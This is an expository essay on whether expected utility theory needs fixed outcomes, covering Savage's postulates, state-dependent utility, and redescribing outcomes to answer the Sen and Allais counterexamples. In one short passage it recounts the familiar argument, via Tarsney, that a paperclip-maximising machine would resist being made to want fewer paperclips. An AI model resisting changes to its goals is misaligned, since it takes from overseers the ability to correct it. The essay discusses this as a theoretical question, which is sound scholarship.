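# Does expected utility theory need fixed outcomes? Context, changing values and agents that are part of their world

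## What expected utility theory says about outcomes

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. A person who follows it works out the possible results of each action, which decision theorists call outcomes, and gives each outcome a number, its utility. She then weights the utilities by how probable the outcomes are and takes an action with the highest weighted sum. Much of the debate about the theory concerns whether people do choose this way, or should. A narrower question is how stable outcomes and their utilities must be for this calculation to work, since people come to want different things and the same result can matter more in one setting than in another.

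Someone deciding whether to apply to a university has two possible acts, applying and not applying. The result of applying depends on whether the university is disposed to accept her, which she does not know. The two possibilities, that it is and that it is not, are the states of the world. An act and a state together determine an outcome. She assigns a probability of 0.4 to the university being disposed to accept her, and her utilities are as follows.

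| | Disposed to accept (0.4) | Disposed to reject (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | Effort, and a place: 20 | Effort, and no place: −10 |
| Do not apply | No effort, no place: 0 | No effort, no place: 0 |

Applying scores 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 and not applying scores 0, so she should apply. If she thought her chance of a place was below one in three, she should not. The states here are dispositions the university has whether or not she applies. "Gets in" and "does not get in" would be poor states because her act affects which one occurs.

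In general, if A(s) is the outcome of act A in state s, p(s) the probability of that state and u the utility function, then

EU(A) = p(s₁) · u(A(s₁)) + … + p(sₙ) · u(A(sₙ)).

Early writers on gambling judged a bet by its average payoff in money, not its average utility. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, retells Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century objection. A pauper finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payoff is 10,000 ducats, but he could reasonably sell the ticket for 9,000. Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the money, meaning what it is worth to its owner. He did not explain why a person should go by this average and ignore, say, how widely the possible results are spread. Representation theorems provided the explanation two centuries later. They prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if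 she were maximising the average of some function.

### Lotteries over given outcomes

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. The objects of preference in it are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a set of outcomes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for a finite set and an agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

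- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, if only by being indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

For any such agent there is a function u on the outcomes such that she weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when the average of u is at least as high under L as under M.

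The proof shows how to assign utilities to outcomes. Savage, who reproduces the argument, picks two outcomes and assigns 1 to the better and 0 to the worse. An outcome between them gets utility v if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and a lottery with chance v of the better outcome and 1 − v of the worse. Suppose a rejected application has utility 0 for the applicant and a place has utility 1. If she is indifferent between staying out and a one-in-three chance of a place, staying out has utility 1/3. The table gives the same utilities on a different scale, multiplied by 30 with 10 subtracted, so rejection is −10, a place is 20 and staying out is 0.

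Any function a·u + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences as u, and no other function does. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares this choice of scale to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double the applicant's utilities and add one, applying scores 5 and staying out scores 1, so applying is still the better option. It therefore makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. We can still compare the differences between outcomes, because their ratios are the same on every scale. For the applicant, the step from staying out to a place is always twice the step from rejection to staying out.

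Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that these can be either objective chances or someone's degrees of belief, but they must be specified before the theorem applies. The set of outcomes must also be specified, and the axioms don't limit what it can contain. Levine suggests using complete trajectories, each a full record of an agent's states, observations and actions.

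### Acts as functions from states to outcomes

The applicant's 0.4 chance is her own judgement, not a probability given to her as part of a lottery. Savage's theory, first published in 1954, derives both such judgements and utilities from preferences among acts. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome, which he calls a "consequence", is anything that may happen to the person, and he includes the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Savage counts two acts as the same if they have the same outcome in every state.

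He then states seven postulates. The person ranks all acts in a single order (P1). Her ranking of two acts depends only on the states in which they differ (P2, a version of what Savage calls the sure-thing principle). Her preferences between outcomes stay the same when she learns that an event has happened, unless she thought the event virtually impossible (P3). Her preference for betting on one event rather than another does not depend on the prize (P4). P4 introduces probability into the theory. If the applicant would rather bet on the university accepting her than on rain tomorrow, she considers acceptance more probable. The other three postulates rule out total indifference, require that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes, and extend the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

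Savage proves from these postulates that there is a unique probability function over events, and a utility function over outcomes that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The proof uses constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that Savage needs a constant act for every outcome but never states this as a postulate.

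### Two readings of utility

Neither theorem settles what a utility is. On the reading Thoma calls constructivist, it only summarises preferences. Savage leaned this way. He wanted a person's decisions to reveal her preferences, at least in principle, and objected to asking her to look inward and report them. On this view, applying scores 2 because of what the applicant prefers, here and in many other possible choices, and the score is not the reason she prefers to apply. Thoma notes the odd consequence that the instruction to maximise expected utility adds nothing for someone who already satisfies the axioms, while someone who violates them has no utility function to maximise. The only advice left is to have coherent preferences.

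Realists, by contrast, take utility to be a psychological quantity, usually the strength of a desire, which exists before any ranking of acts and helps produce it. Pettigrew adopts this reading because he thinks it matches how people deliberate, which is by forming preferences from what they think the world is like and what they value in it. When an experience changes someone's preferences, it does so by first changing her values. On the realist reading, the instruction to maximise expected utility has real content, at least for a person who can tell how strongly she wants things.

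The theorems give realism only modest support, because they show that a coherent agent can be described as an expected utility maximiser, even if her mind works in some other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Savage's theorem allows that a different formula could fit the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better, although inference to the best explanation seems to favour expected utility. Realists can also use an argument from Pettigrew, reported by Thoma, that if utility captures everything an agent cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much utility an act will bring. A rival weighted sum is a worse estimate than a probability-weighted average, because some probability-weighted average is closer to the truth however things turn out. Constructivists cannot use this argument, because for them utility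 is not an independent quantity that an agent could estimate.

The difference matters when preferences change. Suppose the applicant ranks her options differently than she did last year. Each year's preferences yield a utility function with its own arbitrary zero and unit, so a 20 from last year and a 20 from this year are not comparable. If a constructivist says that she wants the place more than she used to, this can only mean that it has risen relative to other outcomes. A realist can say that the desire itself has grown, but then needs a common scale for the two years, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not supply.

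### Three things "fixed outcomes" can mean

The claim that expected utility theory needs fixed outcomes may mean that the list of outcomes must be complete before the choice begins. It may instead mean that an outcome is worth the same whatever state it occurs in, whatever else was on offer and whichever act led to it. Or it may mean that an outcome's worth does not change over time. These claims are independent, and the theory requires them to different degrees.

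The formal set-up of expected utility theory includes a complete list of possible outcomes, though no axiom mentions it. A lottery is a probability distribution over a set of outcomes, and an act is a function from states to outcomes, so without the set there would be no lotteries or acts to have preferences about. Savage considered the objection that people often do not know what their acts would lead to. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, and who does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelette. Savage's answer is to distinguish four states, according to whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. This method can handle only results that the cook has thought of.

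Savage also doubted that anyone could write the list out in full. He called planning a whole life in advance "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess could not be planned completely. People decide within what he called small worlds, which leave out most distinctions. An outcome in a small world is itself a further gamble. For example, a student who gets "a place at the university" may find the course disappointing or run out of money. Savage concluded that an outcome, strictly speaking, is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". He had no general rule for choosing a small world, and he showed that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world it simplifies. In practice, then, the fixed list depends on where someone stopped describing, and the theory gives little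 guidance on where to stop.

The claim that an outcome has the same worth everywhere is partly an axiom and partly built into the formula for expected utility. For states, the axiom is P3, which keeps the order of outcomes the same whatever event the person learns of. The formula goes further. Its utility function u takes only an outcome as input, so, as Gaifman and Liu note, the state in which the outcome arrives makes no difference to its utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries contain no states, so the question of whether utility depends on the state cannot arise there.

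In expected utility theory, an outcome's value does not depend on the menu, meaning the other options available, because the agent uses one ranking for every choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models AI agents as expected utility maximisers moving through a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. These agents rank the branches once and for all, ignoring both the alternatives they face and the choices they have already made. An outcome's value also does not depend on the act that leads to it, because Savage defines an act as no more than its outcomes across the states.

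Pettigrew's version of the theory instead attaches utility to an act and a state together, so passing a driving test after practising can be worth more or less than passing without practice. Expected utility can still be calculated, because the average requires only a number for each combination of act and state. Savage's theorem is what requires that number to depend on the outcome alone. The applicant's table gets the same flexibility by counting her effort as part of the outcome. Some regard this as a harmless change in how outcomes are described, while others object that it shields the theory from every counterexample.

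Neither the axioms nor the set-up of expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to stay the same over time. Savage says that his theory makes no formal reference to time. He treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of plan, so breaking an egg into the bowl, and having toast if that goes wrong, is one act. His postulates constrain only the preferences a person has when she chooses the plan. If on Monday she would rather study philosophy than be a carpenter, and on Tuesday she prefers the reverse, she violates none of them.

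The assumption that preferences stay constant enters when the theory is applied. An economist who predicts next year's purchases from last year's has to assume that tastes have not changed, or else have a separate account of how they changed. Tarsney needs a similar assumption to value reaching a later point in a decision tree. He uses the best expected utility available from that point, assuming that the agent will still be maximising the same function on getting there. The applicant's value of 20 for a place depends on the same assumption, because an offer only gives her the opportunity to enrol. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will have lost interest by the time an offer comes and will turn it down, which by her current preferences is as bad as a rejection. An offer is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5, and applying is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−10) = −4, so she should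 not apply. The theory treats her possible change of preferences as another uncertain fact and values it by her current preferences.

Agents that can change themselves raise problems for all three claims. After three years of study, the applicant may know of outcomes that she could not have listed when she applied. An agent may care about how it came to choose as well as what it got, and if it is embedded, that is, part of the world it is evaluating, its acts can no longer be cleanly separated from the states. Its choice may also alter the utility function used to evaluate that choice. Pettigrew asks whether the agent should then use its present function, a later one, or some weighted mixture. A familiar argument about AI, which Tarsney recounts, assumes the present one. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will resist being made to want fewer, since the change would probably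 lead to fewer paperclips. The axioms require the machine's current preferences to be coherent, but they leave open whether those preferences should give any weight to what it would want afterwards.

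## Whether an outcome is worth the same in every state

In Savage's theory, a dollar, an omelette or a place at a university has the same utility in every state. But the value of ordinary goods can depend on the state. Money can mean less to someone who is seriously ill, and economists who study insurance routinely let utility vary with health. Savage could not do the same, because he wanted to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who turns down a good bet on an event may think the event is improbable, or she may have little use for the prize if it happens. Savage had to rule out the second explanation before he could treat her bets as evidence of her beliefs.

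### What the postulates rule out

Savage's postulates P3 and P4 partly ensure that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Under P3, a person ranks outcomes the same way whichever event she learns has occurred. Under P4, which event she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines the two postulates with a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets. If she lives, the utility to him of a sum of money x is x.

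Suppose Mr Smith thinks her chances are even and would become more cautious if she died, so that x would then have utility √x instead of x. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). With a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). This violates P4, and his bets give no consistent ranking of the two events by probability. Suppose instead that he would give up all worldly concerns if she died, and would then prefer less money to more. If he thinks she will probably live, he prefers more money overall but less money in the event of her death, which violates P3. He has definite beliefs in both versions. It is also not irrational to become more cautious after a bereavement, so Baccelli regards P4 as a condition for measuring beliefs by bets and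 not as a requirement of rationality.

### Outcomes in states where they cannot occur

In P3, comparing two outcomes means comparing the constant acts that yield them in every state, and Savage's proof needs such an act for every outcome. He also assumes, as Gaifman and Liu note, that any two acts can be spliced into a third, which has the outcomes of one act if an event E happens and the outcomes of the other if it does not. Repeatedly splicing constant acts produces every assignment of outcomes to a finite number of events, and the person must have preferences among all of them. Philosophers call this the rectangular field assumption, on which she can rank every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could perform it.

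Savage's omelette example shows how far this goes beyond the options a person really has. In the simplest version, the sixth egg is either good or rotten, and the cook can do three things with it.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
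| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Six outcomes and two states give 6 × 6 = 36 functions from states to outcomes. The table allows only three outcomes in each state, so only nine of these functions fit it. None of the nine is constant, because no outcome appears in both columns. One of the constant functions yields a six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu (2015) remark in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this would take a miracle. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn had already observed in 1970 that two states might have no possible outcomes in common, and he knew of no axiomatic theory that allowed for this.

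Gaifman and Liu accept that Savage's agent is idealised in her logic and calculation, but they object to extending the idealisation to this feat of imagination. The cook can certainly picture the miraculous omelette, they argue, but he also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside things that might really happen in the kitchen. The assumption also fits poorly with Savage's hope that decisions would reveal preferences, since nobody can offer the cook this act and see whether he takes it.

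Less specific outcomes avoid the miracles but bring back the original problem, that an outcome's value can depend on the state. In another of Savage's examples, a woman going on a picnic can afford either a swimsuit or a tennis racquet, and does not know whether the picnic will be near water or near a tennis court. She can own either item in either place, so the constant acts are unproblematic. But she prefers the swimsuit near water and the racquet near the court, which violates P3. Savage concluded that the outcomes should be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racquet while the friends swim. These may well be worth the same wherever they occur, but the constant act for the swim would give her a swim even at a picnic with no water.

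If Savage describes outcomes coarsely, their value depends on the state, but describing them finely enough to fix their value makes them possible only in some states. Splitting outcomes more finely is also a common way to defend other axioms against counterexamples, and each split tends to add constant acts that nobody could perform.

Gaifman and Liu raise two objections to replacing each outcome with a sum of money that the cook considers equally good, even though money can be paid in any state. They doubt that it is clear what such an equivalence means for someone partway through making an omelette. They add that the theory would then lose its main attraction, its ability to evaluate things other than money and goods.

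### Making do with two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu's own solution keeps only two constant acts, one better than the other, with utilities of 1 and 0. Bets between these two are enough to derive the agent's probabilities by Savage's method. To value the six-egg omelette, Gaifman and Liu take an act that yields it if the egg is good, and change the act so that it gives the worse constant outcome if the egg is rotten. They then look for an event B such that the cook is indifferent between this modified act and a bet that gives the better constant outcome if B happens and the worse one if not. The utility of the omelette is the probability of B divided by the probability that the egg is good. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the omelette has utility 0.75. The cook does not have to imagine getting a good omelette when the egg is rotten. The method works for any outcome that some act yields with more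 than zero probability.

Gaifman and Liu's theorem covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. Savage's theory uses his seventh postulate to handle acts with infinitely many, and Gaifman and Liu leave open whether a modified version could do the same in theirs. They think the restriction matters little, since people choose among finitely many options with finitely many results. Savage noted that even the length of a human life has finitely many possible values if we round it to the nearest microsecond, but he wanted infinite sets because they simplify the mathematics.

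In the 2015 version of the theory, Gaifman and Liu go further and attach utility to an outcome together with the event in which it occurs. A swimsuit can be worth more near water than near a tennis court. Two acts can yield the same outcomes with the same probabilities and still differ in value, because the outcomes occur in different events. The agent still maximises an average, but an outcome can have different utilities in different events.

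### Dollars and yen

The two remaining constant acts must each be worth the same in every state, or the probabilities derived from them will be wrong. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016; first published in 1990) uses an example about currencies to show that an agent's preferences do not determine which acts meet this condition.

Suppose that a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, and that the agent can exchange money freely once she knows the rate. She is indifferent between winning a dollar if the first rate holds, if the second holds and if the third holds. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must consider the three rates equally probable. Since each dollar can be exchanged for yen, she is also indifferent between winning ¥100 at the first rate, ¥125 at the second and ¥150 at the third. If instead a yen is worth the same to her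 in every state, and her utility is proportional to the number of yen, her probabilities must satisfy 100q₁ = 125q₂ = 150q₃. Since they add up to 1, they are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| | $1 = ¥100 | $1 = ¥125 | $1 = ¥150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if dollars keep their worth | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability if yen keep their worth | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

Both rows describe the same person with the same preferences. Given a rich enough set of states, she satisfies Savage's postulates whether we list the outcomes in dollars or in yen, and his theorem yields a "unique" probability function for each list. The lists differ only in which acts count as constant. Combining them doesn't help, because a list with both currencies violates P3, as the swimsuit and the racquet did. She prefers ¥125 to a dollar at the first rate and a dollar to ¥125 at the last.

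The example works because expected utility multiplies each utility by a probability. If p and q both give every state some chance, then for any act f and state s,

p(s) · u(f(s)) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)).

If we replace p with q and multiply all the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s), every expected utility therefore stays the same. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we could even represent everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates as having identical beliefs, however differently they bet, and attribute all the differences between them to their utilities.

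Mr Smith's bets can misrepresent his beliefs even if he satisfies every postulate. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of living, but would get half as much out of any sum of money if she died. From his bets, Savage's theorem yields a two-in-three probability that she will live. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the theorem yields a probability of zero that she will die. Mrs Smith would get the wrong answer in both cases, and she couldn't detect the mistake from his bets.

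The same arithmetic explains why the probabilities in one of Savage's small worlds can disagree with those in a larger world. A prize of one yen is a gamble on what the yen will buy. Suppose the three exchange rates are equally probable in the larger world, where a dollar is worth the same at all three. The probability of a rate, as inferred from bets in yen, is then the share of a yen's expected dollar value that comes from that rate. A yen is worth 1/100, 1/125 or 1/150 of a dollar, so the inferred probabilities are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37 instead of 1/3 each.

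A complete description of the world would not remove the error, even though its outcomes would include everything that could affect their worth. Outcomes that complete would usually be possible in only one state each, so most constant acts would again be miraculous. Even if the agent could rank those acts, we could still rescale probabilities and utilities against each other without changing any of her preferences.

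### Evidence beyond betting

The economist Edi Karni has worked on state-dependent utility since the 1980s. He has contributed to an approach that weakens the postulates, so that P4, for example, has to hold only within certain groups of states. Mr Smith could then have one utility function for the states in which his wife lives and another for those in which she dies. This accommodates the cautious husband, but it does not make his probabilities unique.

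Such theories also fail to cover some patterns of preference. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) describes four states in which a sum x has utility x, −x, √x and −√x. P3 holds between the states with x and √x, because both functions increase with money. P4 holds between the states with x and −x, because each is a linear function of the other. The two postulates therefore require different groupings of the states, and Baccelli found no theory that could handle both.

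Karni and David Schmeidler instead used preferences about hypothetical situations as well as actual bets. Suppose we ask Mr Smith to imagine that the operation has an even chance of success. If he would give up 10 in the event of his wife's survival only in return for 20 in the event of her death, then money is worth half as much to him if she dies. His actual bets depend on the product of probability and utility in each state, so once we know how the utilities compare, we can recover the probabilities. But nobody can observe him choosing under a chance he only imagines, so we have to take his word for what he would prefer. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way.

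### Agents who can influence the state

Jacques Drèze, and Karni in his later work, thought that choices could be enough if the agent has some influence over the states she is betting on. Baccelli gives the example of a manager who can decide whether an employee gets a promotion. If she wins $100 when he is promoted, she has a reason to promote him, and if the bet pays on the opposite result, she has a reason not to. The same event therefore has different probabilities under different bets. This makes it harder to rescale her utilities without changing the choices they imply, because a single factor for each state has to fit several probability functions. Baccelli (2019) proves in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that no rescaling works if the agent uses as many linearly independent probability functions as there are states. The proof assumes that her utilities do not also vary with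 the act. The problem remains for expected utility maximisers without influence, but the proof extends to some agents without influence who do not maximise expected utility, such as those who judge each act by the least favourable of several probability functions.

Even an agent who can influence every state may not meet that condition. In a counterexample from Baccelli, the agent can alter the probabilities of three states, but the first and third always have the same probability p. Her preferences are equally consistent with a probability of p/2 for the first and 3p/2 for the third, if we double the utilities in the first state and multiply those in the third by two-thirds. Baccelli also questions whether this method measures the right probability. Someone who consults the manager as an expert wants to know how probable she considers the promotion without her interference, but her bets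 show only how probable she considers it given what she would do to win them.

An agent of this kind also violates P2, the postulate that a ranking of two acts depends only on the states in which they differ. Suppose that the manager controls her own employee's promotion, while a colleague's employee has a fixed one-half chance of getting one. She considers four bets, with these payments:

| | Both promoted | Only the colleague's | Only her own | Neither |
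|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Bet B | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Bet C | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Bet D | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

Under bet A she promotes her employee, which gives her an even chance of 50 or 40. Under B she does not, which gives her an even chance of 50 or 30, so she prefers A to B. Under D she can withhold the promotion and get an even chance of 50 or 100, which is better than anything C offers. She therefore prefers D to C, although C and D differ exactly as A and B do. The value that a payment of 50 in one state adds to a bet depends on the payments in other states, because those payments affect what she does.

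### How much of the utility function the theorem fixes

Rescaling affects utilities less than probabilities. If we multiply all the utilities in a state by the same positive number, the agent still ranks the outcomes there in the same order, and the ratios between differences in utility stay the same. Baccelli concludes that her choices largely reveal her desires even though they leave her beliefs almost entirely open, at least for states to which she gives some chance. Suppose money would be worth half as much to Mr Smith if his wife died. His bets still show that, in each state, going from 0 to 50 matters as much to him as going from 50 to 100, but they don't show that either step matters less to him if she dies.

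Even this conclusion fails if utilities can depend on the act. Baccelli compares two acts across three states with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. One pays 49, 25 and 1, and the other pays 2, 2 and 32. If utility is equal to money, they are worth 25 and 8. Suppose instead that the agent evaluates the first act with a utility of √x and probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. Its expected utility is 5, so it is still worth a certain 25. She evaluates the second with a utility of log₂x and probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Its expected utility is 3, so it is still worth a certain 8. If the changes in probability and utility offset each other like this for every act, she will make the same choices as someone with one utility function and one set of probabilities. A manager could fit this pattern if her efforts made good results more probable but lowered her utility.

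Savage's theorem can therefore provide stronger evidence against a fixed utility function than for one. If a person violates P3 or P4, no single utility function over that list of outcomes will reproduce her preferences when averaged by probability. If she satisfies all the postulates, such a function exists, but so do others that vary with the state or the act and fit her preferences equally well. Karni calls the choice of the fixed one a "convention". Constructivists can accept this, because the alternatives all summarise the same preferences. A realist who asks whether a dollar matters as much to someone in one state as in another is asking about that person's desires, and needs evidence that the person's bets cannot provide.

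## Whether outcomes can be redescribed to include their context

A person may care about the state of the world, but also about what else was on offer, what she would have got by choosing differently, or how she came by a result. A utility function over slices of cake or sums of money cannot reflect these other concerns. Defenders of expected utility theory usually respond by describing outcomes more fully, so that "a slice of cake" becomes "a slice of cake, taken without being greedy". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine how well this works for three well-known counterexamples.

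### A polite guest and four lotteries

The economist Amartya Sen published the simplest of these examples in 1993. A guest has first pick from a plate with a small, a medium and a large slice of cake. She takes the medium one because she politely always leaves the largest slice for someone else. When the plate holds only the small and medium slices, she takes the small one for the same reason. Although the conflict doesn't involve probability, no utility function over slices fits both choices, because the medium slice would need a higher utility than the small one in the first case and a lower utility in the second. The guest violates a condition Sen called property α, which requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it after other options are removed.

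In another of Sen's examples, a woman would rather go to an acquaintance's home for tea than stay away. When the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away, because she has learned something about the household from the larger menu. Expected utility theory already allows people to change their minds when they learn something, so the cake example is harder for the theory to accommodate.

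The French economist Maurice Allais aimed his 1953 counterexample at the averaging of utilities. In it, someone chooses a lottery and then draws one of a hundred numbered balls. The lottery she chose determines the prize for each number, in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lottery B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Lottery C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
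| Lottery D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

A pays 100 for certain, while B pays 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. C has a 0.11 chance of 100, and D has a 0.10 chance of 500. Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C. If an expected utility maximiser prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). If she prefers D to C, then

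0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100), which is the opposite. No utility function over sums of money satisfies both.

Allais's own version did not use numbered balls and challenged von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The balls turn the lotteries into acts, so the choices conflict with Savage's P2 instead. A and B differ only on balls 1 to 11, and C and D differ in exactly the same way, so P2 requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

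Allais gave two reasons for violating the axiom. First, a prudent person will take a certain 100 million rather than accept even a small risk of getting nothing, but in the choice between C and D she will probably get nothing either way, so she may as well try for the larger prize. Second, Allais argued that the 1% chance of drawing ball 11 matters more in B, where it is the only way to end up with nothing, than in D, where it raises the chance of getting nothing from 89% to 90%.

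### Putting politeness and regret into the outcome

Each conflict disappears if we change the list of outcomes. The guest's options become "the largest slice", "the second-largest slice" and "the smallest slice of three", and she takes the second-largest both times. In the tea example, "tea where tea is the only offer" and "tea where cocaine is also on offer" become separate outcomes. For Allais's lotteries, we separate two ways of winning nothing. Someone who chose B and drew ball 11 would bitterly regret passing up a certain 100 million, while someone who chose D and won nothing would regret her choice less, since she would probably have won nothing with C as well.

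Suppose the utilities are 120 for 500 million, 100 for 100 million, 0 for an ordinary zero and −200 for a zero with regret. Then the expected utilities are 100 for A, 12 + 89 − 2 = 99 for B, 11 for C and 12 for D, so the person maximises expected utility by making Allais's choices. P2 no longer applies to her, because B and D now have different outcomes on ball 11.

Decision theorists saw early on that redescribing outcomes in this way was too easy. Howard Raiffa described the move in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty", both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. If we may split an outcome whenever someone seems to violate an axiom, no choice counts as a violation and the axioms can't guide anyone.

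### Rules for telling outcomes apart

Philosophers have responded with rules for when two outcomes count as different. John Broome separates two outcomes when some difference between them makes a preference for one of them rational, and otherwise treats them as the same outcome. Lara Buchak drew two other rules from the work of James Dreier and Philip Pettit. The rule from Dreier's work counts outcomes as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The one from Pettit's counts them as different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

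In Broome's rule, "rational" may mean only that the guest's choices are coherent if we assume she wants to be polite, or it may mean that politeness is a good reason to give up cake. Baccelli and Mongin think decision theory deals only with the first kind of rationality. But Dreier pointed out that the rule allows too much on that reading. A guest who took the small slice on a whim would count as coherent because some other guest could have taken it out of politeness.

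Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, objects that Broome's rule can also wrongly count a choice as irrational. Imagine someone who prefers one outcome to another, although reason requires her to be indifferent, and who pays a little to get it. Broome's rule treats the two outcomes as one, with a single utility, so her payment looks like a failure to maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks that only her desire is irrational, and that she acts as she should given what she wants.

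Dreier's rule avoids both problems but requires us to know the agent's preferences, which Dreier suggests we learn by asking her. This may work for the guest, although she might recognise the polite choice and not care about it. Asking is less promising for Allais's lotteries, because someone may well say that she avoided B because she would have regretted it, but that doesn't show that she regards the zero in B and the zero in D as different outcomes. We can't tell from her choices either, because nobody can offer her a direct choice between a zero with regret and a zero without it.

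Baccelli and Mongin argue that Pettit's rule adds little because the properties someone wants are her reasons for her preferences, so the rule should separate the same outcomes as Dreier's. If they had to pick a rule, they would pick Dreier's and use Broome's as a charitable guess when asking the agent is impractical.

### Three redescriptions worked out in full

Baccelli and Mongin think that all these rules miss larger problems. One is that redescriptions are often incomplete. Someone who chooses A and draws ball 5 has missed 500 million and may regret that too, but the usual redescription mentions regret only on ball 11. Another is that the redescribed axioms hold trivially. Property α restricts choices from overlapping menus, and after redescription the guest's two menus no longer overlap in the required way. They would like the axiom, given the guest's first choice, to imply her puzzling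 second choice rather than just permit it. They also complain that defenders of redescription ignore existing theories of norms, regret and disappointment, which Baccelli and Mongin use to test each case.

In a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, a norm forbids some options on each menu and the agent chooses among the rest. The guest choosing cake can then have an ordinary preference for more of it. Politeness forbids the large slice when there are three, so she takes the medium one, but it forbids the medium slice when there are only two. A version of property α for permitted options still holds, but only trivially, because the medium slice is not permitted on the smaller menu. For the tea, Bossert treats accepting the invitation as an uncertain option that might lead to either kind of household. The offer of cocaine removes the uncertainty and so changes the option, which makes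 the choices coherent, but again only trivially.

Regret does worse with Allais's lotteries. Under a standard rule, minimax regret, an option's regret for each ball is how far it falls short of the best result for that ball, and the agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the utilities above, the largest regret is 20 for A (balls 1 to 10) and 100 for B (ball 11), so she chooses A. But the largest regrets for C and D are also 20 and 100, so she chooses C. Balls 12 to 100 make no difference to the comparison, so under this rule the zero in B carries the same regret as the zero in D. Some versions of regret theory do reproduce Allais's choices, but they assume a separate draw for each lottery.

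Disappointment depends on how a result compares with what the same lottery might have paid. Suppose utility is the sum won minus 1.1 times any shortfall from the lottery's average payoff. The average payoffs of A, B, C and D are 100, 139, 11 and 50. Their expected utilities are then 100, 99.29, 0.23 and 0.5, so the agent chooses A and D, as Allais recommended. The example depends on averaging over each lottery's results. Baccelli and Mongin reach the same conclusion by ranking lotteries by their worst results, but that rule favours C over D, since a zero falls 11 short of the average in C and 50 short in D.

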